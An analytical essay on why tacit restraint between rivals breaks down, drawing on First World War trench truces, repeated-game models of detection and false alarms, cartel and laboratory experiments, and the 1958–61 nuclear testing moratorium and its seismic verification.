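# Why tacit restraint between rival states collapses: observability, deniability and technological change

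## What tacit restraint is and how it can end

Tacit restraint means holding back from an act in the expectation that a rival will do the same, without a binding agreement. Scholars of international politics have used the idea to explain why armies at war did not use poison gas, and why rival powers have at times stopped exploding nuclear devices or destroying satellites though no treaty in force required it. Such restraint needs no negotiation or ratification, but an injured party has no text to appeal to, so it lasts only while each side believes the other is still holding back.

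### The trench truces

The most closely studied example comes from the First World War. Late in 1914 the armies on the Western Front dug in, and the same units began to face each other for long periods across a few hundred yards of ground. In many sectors they stopped trying to kill one another, an arrangement soldiers called "live and let live". The British sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed it in *Trench Warfare 1914-18* (1980) from diaries, letters and memoirs covering nearly all of Britain's fifty-seven divisions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod then analysed Ashworth's material in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), using a theory of how enemies come to cooperate. Large battles took up only about a tenth of soldiers' time in combat, according to Pan Macmillan's synopsis of Ashworth's book. The rest of the time, the men had some choice about how hard to fight.

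The restraint may have begun with meals. Both sides fetched their rations after dark, and in November 1914 a British non-commissioned officer noticed that after a couple of quiet nights the ration parties had grown careless and were laughing and talking on the way back. At Christmas the two sides met in the open. Yvonne Chiu, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, puts the number of British and German soldiers who stopped fighting at 100,000. Over the following months some units arranged truces by shouts or signals. In one sector the men reserved eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and snipers on both sides did not fire at certain places marked by a flag. Headquarters suppressed these open arrangements with little trouble by court-martialling several soldiers and punishing whole battalions, and spoken truces became rare.

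The truces that survived did not require the two sides to talk. Patrols chose routes on which they would not meet, riflemen aimed high, and gunners shelled the same spot at the same hour. A German soldier remembered a British gun that fired at seven every evening, so punctually that men could set their watches by it. A few crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Units could report all this as combat, with times and ammunition used, but the men opposite understood from its regularity that nobody meant them harm.

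Both sides also took care to show that they were not holding back out of weakness. German snipers would fire at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. Each side answered breaches with more force than it had received. One British officer wrote that his men seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans sent back three for every one. Axelrod thinks such exchanges usually died down because the side that started them let the matter drop and because many shots missed. Battalions rotated about every eight days, and the departing men explained the local rules to their replacements.

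Senior commanders wanted the truces stopped, but from a distance they could not tell who was shooting to kill. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent headquarters a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no-man's-land. Raids ended this kind of pretence. Parties of ten to two hundred men attacked the enemy's trenches with orders to kill or capture. Prisoners proved success, and casualties proved at least that the men had tried. A battalion that had been raided did not know whether more raids would follow, and headquarters now also set the scale of the reply, so retaliation no longer died down as it had before. On Axelrod's account, the British command ordered raids to show the French that it was doing its part and because it believed they raised morale, not to end the truces. The Bristol Radical History Group's *The Christmas Truce(s)* instead describes raiding as an explicit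 attempt to break them.

Truces also broke down for reasons other than raids. In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, the philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) went back to Ashworth's book and found a much messier history than Axelrod's. Truces existed only about a quarter of the time, overwhelmingly between non-elite units, and breaches were common well before raiding spread. Tunnelling under enemy trenches also disrupted truces, as did friction between frontline troops and others in the same army. The Bristol Radical History Group gives a higher figure, a third to a half of the British–German line, and adds gas and the offensives of 1916 to the causes of decline. The lower figure is safer because Northcott and Alexandrova cite Ashworth's pages for it.

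The truces depended on soldiers being able to see at once when the men opposite broke the peace, and on commanders behind the lines being unable to see that their own men were keeping it. They failed when raids gave commanders a way to check, even though soldiers could still see the enemy's breaches. The parallel with states is loose because a government has no headquarters above it. But it does have armed services and agencies beneath it, some of which may want to carry out the act it is refraining from.

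### The prisoner's dilemma and reciprocity

Axelrod read the quiet sectors as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if both had held back. Weakening the enemy today improved a battalion's chance of surviving if a major battle came tomorrow, so two battalions that met only once would both have shot. But the battalions in the trenches faced each other day after day, and one that broke the peace gave up the quiet weeks it could otherwise have expected. One soldier observed that the British could easily have shelled the crowded supply road behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would then have shelled the British one.

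Repeated interaction makes restraint possible, and rivals usually maintain it through reciprocity. The simplest reciprocal strategy, "tit for tat", is to hold back at first and then copy the other side's last move. It won the computer tournaments in which Axelrod set strategies against each other. In a later memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod credits that success to never striking first, answering a breach promptly, and returning to cooperation as soon as the other side does.

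The memoir also describes a serious weakness. If one side wrongly believes that the other has struck, it retaliates, and the two can go on retaliating against each other for a long time. In simulations, letting some breaches pass, perhaps one in ten, mostly solves this problem, but people can exploit the leniency. At a US–Soviet conference in 1988, Axelrod had the American security scholar Catherine Kelleher play the game against Sergei Blagovolin, a Soviet specialist in nuclear strategy, and warned both that each move had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong. Kelleher began with a deliberate breach and cooperated in only three of nine rounds. As she had expected, Blagovolin put most of the American breaches down to accident. A single game before an audience proves little about how states behave, but this one shows how a known rate of error can help someone hide deliberate cheating.

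There is less evidence about governments. The memoir cites Paul Huth's study of fifty-eight attempts between 1885 and 1983 to deter an immediate threat. Matching the attacker's military moves raised the chance of success by 33 per cent, compared with doing less or doing more. Those attempts took place in crises, with troops already moving, so the study doesn't show whether reciprocity can also restrain two states for years from something they would like to do.

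Some critics doubt that the soldiers faced a prisoner's dilemma. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2008) argued in *Methodology as ideology* that holding fire reduced the soldiers' own immediate risk. In a later post on Good Authority, he added that commanders had to manipulate the situation to get men to shoot. The model in *Hierarchical Incentives and the Evolution of Local Cooperation in Wartime* (Becchetti, Salustri and Solferino, 2026) assumes similar preferences, with a unit preferring quiet if the enemy keeps quiet and fighting if the enemy fights. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs only confidence in the other.

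Becchetti and colleagues then let commanders penalise units that hold their fire. While the penalty is small, general peace and general fighting are both stable, and the initial share of peaceable units determines which prevails. As the penalty grows, peace needs a larger share of peaceable units to survive. Once the penalty exceeds the amount by which soldiers prefer mutual quiet to firing on a passive enemy, only fighting is stable. A slight tightening of discipline can therefore end a truce that had looked secure. This result is theoretical and adds no new historical evidence, though it fits the raids well.

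Gelman's objection probably holds for much of the rifle fire. It fits less well with the threefold retaliation and the displays of marksmanship, which would have had little purpose if nobody on the other side had been tempted to attack. Gunners could do great damage at little risk, and the infantry gave them delicacies in the hope that they would not start trouble. The trench case is more an illustration than a test, as Axelrod admits in the memoir, because he picked it from a huge number of possible events.

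### What counts as tacit restraint

The dispute matters because a state that has no wish to act is not showing restraint. One soldier wrote that some sectors were quiet because neither side intended to advance there. To call a quiet period restraint, one needs evidence that each side could have acted, stood to gain by acting, and based its choice on what the other did. Good evidence of this includes retaliation after a breach, forces that a government keeps ready in case the rival resumes, and records of officials arguing for waiting because the rival is waiting.

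In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how rivals settle on a limit without discussing it. He argued that they tend to converge on limits that stand out from the alternatives. "No gas" is such a limit, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and two enemies who cannot talk are unlikely to arrive at the same answers. The gun that fired at seven each evening worked the same way, since anyone could learn the rule by watching and would notice a departure from it.

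Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as a state's attempt to influence another state's choices through its own behaviour rather than through diplomatic exchange. It is bargaining rather than coercion because the outcome requires some voluntary action by both sides. One of their examples is a state at war that refrains from using chemical weapons in the hope that its opponent will do the same.

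Tacit restraint becomes an informal understanding once one or both sides put it into words without making it legally binding, as soldiers did when they arranged truces by shouting. A treaty binds the parties in law, as the 1899 Hague declaration against expanding bullets did. In practice these categories overlap, and Downs and Rocke note that states rarely rely on action alone or on formal talks alone. They quote a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that used both words and action, but relied mainly on action to persuade the Soviet Union. The United States would temporarily put half its strategic forces out of use, partly by piling twenty metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos, and would invite the Soviets to follow within six weeks.

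Actions are easy to misread. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists four sources of uncertainty between rivals: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation, and problems of control, where a government's forces do something it did not intend. In an example of the last from the First World War trenches, a salvo landed while British and Saxon soldiers were standing in full view of each other, and a Saxon shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. The British had an explanation within minutes, but states seldom learn so much so quickly.

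### Collapse, erosion and displacement

Restraint can end in open collapse, when one side resumes the act without concealment and the other follows. This kind of collapse can be dated, and the historian should find a sharp rise in the act, orders or public statements releasing forces to carry it out, and a second party that cites the first's breach as its reason. The order of events matters because a government that had already decided to resume may use a rival's breach as an excuse.

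When restraint erodes, it has no clear end date. Breaches become more frequent or more serious, responses to them weaken, and each side stretches its idea of what the restraint allows while still claiming to observe it. Showing erosion requires several years of records, collected with roughly constant means of detection, because better sensors or more diligent investigators would raise the number of breaches detected even if behaviour had not changed.

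In displacement, the original act stays rare, but the rivals turn to a neighbouring act that the restraint does not cover, or to one that is harder to see. Tunnelling was partly like this, since men could dig towards an enemy trench beneath ground where nobody was firing. Evidence of displacement would be a fall in the covered act and a rise in the neighbouring one at about the same time, preferably by the same organisations with the same budgets. Even that is not conclusive if the neighbouring act was already becoming more common for other reasons. Anyone who counts only the covered act can easily mistake displacement for successful restraint.

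Three causes might produce these outcomes. If a state cannot see its rival's breaches, it may be exploited without knowing it, or may breach first out of suspicion. If it can see a breach but cannot tell who committed it, it has nobody to punish and the guilty party can deny responsibility. New technology can also increase the gain from a breach, or reduce its drawbacks, until the bargain no longer suits one side.

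The rival explanation is that restraint collapses because political relations get worse. In that case, restraint should weaken across many fields at about the same time, even over acts that everyone can see and attribute, whereas if concealment is the cause, the failures should be concentrated where acts are hidden. Axelrod found that the trench raids bred an ethic of revenge, so hostility was both a result of the breakdown and a reason it continued, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether hidden computing power and covert cyber sabotage make restraint over artificial intelligence inherently less stable than restraint over acts that rivals can see.

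## When holding back pays: temptation, detection and error

A state that could gain from a breach has to weigh that gain against what it would lose if its rival found out. Game theorists write this comparison as an inequality and can then work out how good detection has to be for restraint to hold.

### The basic condition

Suppose two states face each other year after year. Each receives a payoff R in a year when both hold back, and a smaller payoff P in a year of open rivalry, when neither does. A state that breaks restraint while the other still holds back receives T, which is larger than R. To each state, a payoff next year is worth a fraction d of the same payoff now. The rival detects a breach with probability q. If it does, restraint ends for good, and both states receive P from the following year on.

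A breach brings an immediate gain of T − R. It also puts at risk the R − P that restraint would have brought in every later year. Adding up those later years with the weights d, d², d³ and so on gives d·(R − P)/(1 − d), and the state loses this sum with probability q. Holding back therefore pays when q·d·(R − P)/(1 − d) is at least T − R. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the usual form:

d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R)

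The same condition applies to a state that plans to cheat every year until it is caught, because it faces the same choice again after each year it escapes detection.

If R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the future benefit at stake is worth 18. When T = 5, a breach gains 2, so q must be at least 2/18, or 0.11. Restraint can therefore survive even if eight breaches in nine go unnoticed. When T = 15, a breach gains 12 and q must be at least 0.67. Above T = 21, the immediate gain exceeds 18 and no amount of monitoring is enough, because a state would gain from a breach even if it were certain to be caught.

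Patience matters as much as detection. With d = 0.8, perhaps because a government expects to lose office soon, the future at stake is worth only 8. The required q for T = 5 rises to 0.25, and no q is high enough for T = 15.

The speed of detection also matters. Suppose detection is certain but slow, and a cheating state collects T every year until it is caught. With d back at 0.9, restraint at T = 5 survives a delay of up to six years. At T = 15, it survives a delay of one year but not two.

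These payoffs are invented, and nobody can measure a government's real ones, so the inequality is more useful for showing which changes matter and how they trade off. It also treats q as fixed, although states can improve detection by spending more on it. Doing so risks exposing secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled. q should reflect only evidence that the rival would act on, so it falls when the rival learns of a breach but cannot tell who committed it.

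### False alarms

So far, evidence of a breach has appeared only when there was one. Let f be the chance of an alarm in a year when nobody has cheated, and let q now be the chance of an alarm in a year when somebody has. If any alarm ends restraint for good, false alarms do harm in two ways. They narrow the difference that cheating makes to the risk of punishment, from q to q − f. They also make restraint less valuable, because it may end anyway. The extra benefit of restraint over permanent rivalry, which was (R − P)/(1 − d), shrinks to (R − P)/(1 − d + d·f). Comparing a breach with another year of restraint then gives:

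d·(q − f)·(R − P) ≥ (T − R)·(1 − d + d·f)

With f = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, q must be at least 0.21 to sustain restraint when T = 5. When T = 15, q would have to be at least 1.02, which is impossible. The table shows the lowest q that sustains restraint at several levels of T and f.

| | f = 0 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
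| T = 10 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| T = 15 | 0.67 | 0.74 | none | none |
| T = 21 | 1.00 | none | none | none |
| Average years before a false alarm | no limit | 100 | 20 | 10 |

Even if nobody ever cheats, restraint with f = 0.05 lasts only twenty years on average. If it collapsed after twenty years, with each government accusing the other, a historian could not infer from the collapse alone that either had cheated.

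More sensitive monitoring can therefore do harm. An intelligence service that lowers its standard of proof will catch more breaches but also raise more false alarms. Where the temptation is small, as at T = 5, a detection probability (q) of 0.3 and a false-alarm probability (f) of 0.01 are more than enough to deter cheating. Doubling q to 0.6 while f rises to 0.10 would still deter it, but the relationship's value to each side would drop from about 28 to about 20, compared with 10 for permanent rivalry.

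### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Ending restraint for good after one alarm is a drastic rule, and economists studying cartels found a milder one. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices up, usually by limiting output. Courts won't enforce such an agreement, so its members are in much the same position as rival states without a treaty. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) asked how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. In their model, each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output. A low price may mean that another firm secretly sold more than agreed, or only that customers bought less.

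The firms respond by competing openly for a fixed time whenever the price falls below a set level, then returning to collusion. If they set the level and the length of the price war correctly, no firm gains by cheating, so none does. Price wars still happen because demand sometimes falls by itself. Every firm can work out that the others have been honest, but they all join the price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices since nobody had cheated.

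With the earlier numbers (T = 5, f = 0.05 and q = 0.5), permanent punishment deters cheating and leaves each side with a relationship worth about 23.8. The milder rule, a four-year suspension, also deters cheating and raises that value to about 27.3, compared with 30 in a world without error. Three years would be slightly too short. Larger temptations require longer suspensions, and beyond some point even a permanent one is too weak.

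On this account, a period of open rivalry followed by a return to restraint may be part of the arrangement rather than a sign that it has failed. But the model assumes that all the firms in a cartel see the same price, so they start and stop the price war together. Governments often have no such shared signal. If a secret source prompts one state to abandon restraint, its rival may see only an unprovoked act of hostility.

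### When the rival does not know what was seen

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, distinguish three problems between adversaries. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception is imperfect observation of its actions, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has itself perceived. Their example is US House speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a significant escalation.

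Their main model is an assurance game between two states. A "normal" state wants to match what its opponent does, but the opponent may be a "bad" state, which always acts aggressively. The states take turns moving first, and the second mover occasionally mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one.

One such mistake does more damage when mistakes are rare. Suppose a state initially sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival is bad. If peaceful acts look hostile 5 per cent of the time, then by Bayes' rule a single hostile-looking act raises that estimate to 51 per cent. If they look hostile only 1 per cent of the time, the same act raises it to 84 per cent, because error is a less plausible explanation.

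When both sides can see that a misperception has occurred, two normal states always reach lasting peace. The state whose act was misread understands why the other has turned hostile and keeps making peaceful moves until the other reads one correctly. When the misperception is private, the first state doesn't know that its peaceful act looked hostile. It sees only the aggressive reply, takes that as evidence of a bad opponent and turns aggressive itself, which the other side takes as confirmation of its suspicion. If errors are rare enough for a hostile-looking act to destroy trust, one early mistake can leave two states that both want peace in permanent conflict.

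*Cycles of Conflict*, an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), adds a way for conflict to end. In its model, each generation of leaders knows whether there is conflict now but not how it began. The longer the two sides have dealt with each other, the more chances there have been for a mistake to start a conflict, so the present conflict reveals less about the opponent. With a 1 per cent error rate and the same 5 per cent starting suspicion, the suspicion caused by a hostile act falls from 84 per cent to 22 per cent after twenty rounds. With a 5 per cent error rate, it falls below 8 per cent. Eventually one side tries a peaceful act, and peace lasts until the next mistake.

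So better information has a mixed effect in this model. Rarer errors start fewer conflicts, but each conflict lasts longer because it looks more like proof of bad intent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the long-run share of time spent in conflict does not approach zero even as errors become extremely rare. This contradicts the political scientist Andrew Kydd's single-encounter model, which implied that conflicts between peaceable states would be a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky illustrate their model with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 until a power-sharing agreement in 1957. This pattern of wars and truces fits their model, but it would also fit several others.

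Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume, for simplicity, that each player cares only about the current round. Nobody in these models cheats for gain or punishes to deter. Peace fails because the players fear each other, whereas in the inequality above it fails because they are tempted to cheat. Which explanation fits a given case depends on whether the states would prefer to hold back if they could trust each other. Axelrod and his critics disagree on the same question about the trenches.

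Visibility to both sides also matters when one of them is tempted to cheat. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that a state could deter a rival with a tripwire, a line whose crossing would bring a response. Acemoglu and Wolitzky set out three conditions under which this can work even when the defender sees the rival's acts imperfectly. Both states must be patient, a small increase in aggression must make an extreme signal much more likely, and both states must see that signal. If only the defender sees it, the defender is tempted to overlook an alarm, reasoning that a rival who expects punishment has probably not cheated. The rival can foresee this, so deterrence fails.

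Noise also weakens the incentive to keep a breach small. In a one-off version of the same model, a state that demands slightly less than it could get receives almost no credit for it, because the other side can't see the difference clearly, so it may as well demand everything. The result depends on the two sides meeting only once, but it suggests one reason a rule of "none at all" may be easier to keep than a rule of "not too much".

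### Breakout

All the punishments considered so far assume that the injured state can still punish. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that this assumption is often wrong when it comes to weapons. The prisoner's dilemma has no move in which a player uses the arms it has built. If that move is added, a state that held back while its rival armed may be permanently weakened or conquered, so its threat to resume arming later would not deter the rival.

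In Fearon's model, two states choose in each period whether to build a unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate from one period to the next. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender, and the winner takes over the loser permanently. The states can safely stop building only when neither could win by adding one more unit before the other responds. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, they can stop at one unit each. If it needs one and a half times, they must go on to three each, and if it needs only 1.1 times, to eleven. If any advantage is enough to win, they never stop.

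The extra unit represents "breakout", the amount a state can build before its rival sees it and reacts. Worse monitoring increases that amount, and so raises the lowest level of arms at which the two states can stop building. As long as conquest is worth the cost of building, any lower level is unstable, even if both states are patient and threaten to retaliate.

That is a problem for limits like "no gas", the kind Schelling favoured. One hidden unit makes the greatest difference when the limit is zero, because a state with one unit then faces a state with none. In Fearon's worked example with m = 1.5, failing to build during the first three rounds leads to certain attack or coercion, whereas a one-unit gap at higher levels usually closes without war.

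Breakout can be added to the earlier inequality. Suppose that a breach wins outright with probability s, after which the winner receives W every year. If it fails, the rival detects it for certain and both states receive P from then on. Holding back pays when:

R ≥ (1 − d)·T + d·[s·W + (1 − s)·P]

R stays at 3, P at 1 and d at 0.9. W is 6, as though the winner took over the loser's share, and T is 0, because the attempt uses up everything the state would have earned that year. Such a breach would make no sense without the prospect of winning, but restraint fails once the chance of success exceeds 0.47, even though a failed attempt is always detected. If the states become more patient and d rises to 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.41. Patience helped restraint in the original condition, but here it makes an attempt more attractive, because the state gives up one year's earnings for a lasting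 gain if it wins.

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, reach a similar conclusion with a fuller model in which the winner of a war sometimes has the chance to eliminate the loser at a fixed cost. If elimination is permanent, more patience makes peace without arms harder to sustain, and very patient states end up fighting. If the loser can recover, cooperation becomes possible again, often in cycles of peace, arming and war. They assume that states see each other's arms and that diplomacy always finds the best available outcome, so the result does not depend on concealment or error.

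They also let the value of the disputed resource change from year to year. When the value is high, so is the temptation, and the states may have to arm to keep the peace, then disarm once the value falls. Technology could raise the temptation in the same way, but technical advances are seldom reversed.

These models apply only where a breach could be decisive. A state with a large nuclear arsenal does not lose it because its rival has carried out one secret test. Fearon notes that states hardly ever start from zero arms, and that statistical studies find only twenty to thirty arms races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War. Few acts of theft or sabotage eliminate a rival. In intermediate cases, however, a breach leaves the victim able to punish but less able than before. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, treats this as a matter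 of degree. States can limit their military competition, but only up to the point at which attacking would become the better choice, a limit he calls the "war constraint".

### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, researchers can vary the quality of information, which they cannot do for a past rivalry like the Cold War. In the usual design, pairs of subjects play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly for money without knowing when the game will end, and the experimenter controls what each player learns about the other's moves.

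Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, gave both players the same imperfect signal and varied the noise. Subjects earned less as noise increased, as the theory predicts. With little noise they earned less than the theoretical maximum, so good monitoring alone did not produce all the possible cooperation. They earned more than the maximum when there was a lot of noise, which calculations about detection and punishment can't explain. Some subjects must have cooperated for other reasons or misjudged how easily they could get away with cheating.

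Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, instead put the error in the moves, so the game sometimes carried out the action a player had not chosen. Subjects cooperated substantially more in the treatments where the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, meaning that self-interested players could sustain it. In those treatments, cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were "lenient", meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection, and many were "forgiving", meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing. FORRT's replication database records one repeat of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

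Leniency can help partly because it keeps some false alarms from ending restraint. With T = 5, q = 0.5 and f = 0.05, two states could ignore seven alarms in ten, chosen at random, and still deter cheating. Restraint would then last 67 years on average instead of 20. With T = 10 and a much better q of 0.9, they could ignore only about four in ten. States have more room for leniency when the temptation is small or detection is good, but leniency becomes dangerous as the temptation grows. It also makes deliberate cheating easier to hide, as Kelleher showed against Blagovolin.

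*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) comes closest to the problem of secret intelligence. It compares the same game under perfect information, a noisy signal that both players saw, and a noisy signal that each saw alone. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three conditions. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient under imperfect information, which reduced the damage done by noise. The finding tempers the bleak result about private misperception but does not refute it. Players in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model fear that their opponent will never cooperate, and a laboratory game with known payoffs gives subjects less cause for that fear.

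States may be uncertain about the stakes as well as about each other's conduct. Rojas's *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a cartel experiment that varied both kinds of uncertainty. In one treatment, based on a model by Green and Porter, subjects did not know the state of demand and saw only a noisy public signal of what the others had done. Another followed a model by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which firms can foresee demand and monitor each other perfectly, and a third lay in between. Outside the laboratory, poor monitoring and uncertain stakes often occur together, so a historian who finds restraint failing under both can't easily say which was responsible.

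These experiments can show whether people respond to detection, error and the future in the direction theory predicts, because the experimenter sets those conditions and can change one at a time. They can also show that ordinary people find workable ways to cope with noise. But they cannot provide values of q or f for two governments, because the subjects, mostly university students, play for small sums under rules that everyone knows. Fudenberg and colleagues, for example, promised subjects $10 for attending, matched them at random with others in the room, kept their identities secret and forbade them to talk.

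Unlike subjects in these prisoner's dilemma games, rival governments know each other's history and can talk, which should make restraint easier. But they may disagree about what counts as a breach, and each acts through agencies with aims of their own, which should make restraint harder. It is therefore unclear whether the games overstate or understate how easily states can maintain restraint. The games also don't test breakout or deliberate concealment, because a subject cannot remove the other player or invest in hiding a move.

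## Nuclear explosive testing: how visible is the visible case?

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is about as hard to hide as anything a state can do. It scatters radioactive debris across borders, and a large one sends a pressure wave around the world. Yet the informal halt to testing that began in 1958 ended after less than three years, so the certainty of being seen was not enough to hold rivals back.

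### The moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing but would resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. Both Western powers went ahead with tests they had already planned. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could identify explosions as small as about five kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT.) In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, provided the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union tested after that date, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped.

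The understanding survived an open breach in its first week. Doubts about hidden breaches did more to weaken it. Data from American underground shots showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had supposed. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that testing in a large enough underground cavity could reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 300. At the end of that year Eisenhower let the formal pledge lapse and said the United States considered itself free to test, but would give notice first. The Soviet government said that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

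During the moratorium, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out "hydronuclear" experiments, which used conventional explosives to compress small amounts of fissile material. In some, a chain reaction just began to grow and released a trivial amount of nuclear energy. The US government did not count these as nuclear tests. American critics of the moratorium suspected the Soviet Union of testing underground. In the summer of 1961, a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that secret tests were possible but that it had no evidence of any. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in the 1990s shows none between November 1958 and September 1961.

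The Soviet Union resumed testing openly. On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would restart that autumn, and dismissed a note from the physicist Andrei Sakharov arguing that this would only help the Americans. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and carried out the first test on 1 September. More than forty followed in about two months, including one of roughly fifty megatons. In its announcement, the government cited the French tests and Western military preparations over Berlin, but Khrushchev had decided weeks earlier, and France had by then been testing for a year and a half.

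Khrushchev could be sure that the United States would detect these tests, and nearly sure that it would answer them. Either the gain from testing had grown or he no longer saw much value in further restraint. The second is easy to believe because the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the Paris summit had then collapsed, and the Berlin Wall had gone up two weeks before the announcement. This case therefore fits the rival explanation, worsening political relations, better than any explanation based on concealment.

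Concealment still mattered, because Washington had missed the Soviet preparations. The United States tested underground on 15 September 1961 but could not begin a full atmospheric series until April 1962, more than five months after the Soviet series had ended. Hiding the preparations gave Khrushchev a head start that made the breach more valuable, even though he could not hide the breach. Kennedy drew that lesson in March 1962, when he said the United States would not again offer a moratorium without inspection.

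### How sensors find an explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, has never entered into force, but its monitoring network is already running. By February 2026 the network had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

Seismometers are the main tool for detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so it produces strong compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, one block of rock slips past another, which produces stronger shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. Underwater microphones cover the oceans, and infrasound sensors pick up very low-frequency sound from explosions in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles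 and gases. Only those radioactive traces can prove that an explosion was nuclear, and a deep, well-sealed test may release too little to reach a station.

According to Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the yield at Hiroshima (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). It detected all six North Korean tests.

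That threshold applies worldwide, and detection at known test sites can be much better. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which suggests that the network may be able to detect explosions of a few tonnes or less at such sites. Analysts search a faint new signal for the pattern recorded from earlier blasts at the same place. A state that wanted to hide a test would therefore do better to avoid its old test site, although its tunnels, instruments and staff are there.

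Monitoring for weaker signals also picks up more earthquakes. Each one-unit drop in magnitude adds about ten times as many natural events, and a few of them will look like explosions. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, reports that the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test in 1997. According to Rudaw, Floyd had to rebut social media claims that two seismic events in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret tests.

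### Muffling the signal

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close against the rock, so the blast crushes and cracks the rock and sends a strong shock into the ground. Decoupling can weaken this shock by hanging the device in a large cavity, where the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls. The pressure on the walls can then stay low enough for the rock to spring back rather than break, so much less energy leaves as seismic waves.

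The United States tried muffling a nuclear explosion in 1966, in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi, where an earlier nuclear explosion had left a cavity. The test, named Sterling, had a yield of about 380 tonnes and produced a seismic signal about a seventieth of the normal size. This is the largest reduction on record, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies that Liang summarises. It is well short of the three-hundredfold reduction Latter predicted. The Academies expected the signal to be reduced by a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock.

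With a detection threshold of 500 tonnes, a decoupling factor of 20 would in principle hide ten kilotons, and a factor of 70 would hide thirty-five. In practice, a state could hide far less. The volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield, and the tester must dispose of the excavated rock without satellites detecting it, keep radioactive gas from leaking and avoid nearby seismic stations. It also can't know beforehand how much the cavity will muffle the explosion, which the Academies thought would be a difficult technical problem in itself. Decoupling is a much more plausible way to hide a few hundred tonnes than a few tens of kilotons.

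### Three inspections or seven

Latter's cavity and the earthquake problem both led American negotiators to demand that inspectors visit the site when instruments could not settle what had caused a tremor. The Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies and wanted as few as possible, an early case of the transparency–security trade-off. The Americans reduced their demand from about twenty visits a year to seven by February 1963. Khrushchev had offered two or three in December 1962 and would not go higher.

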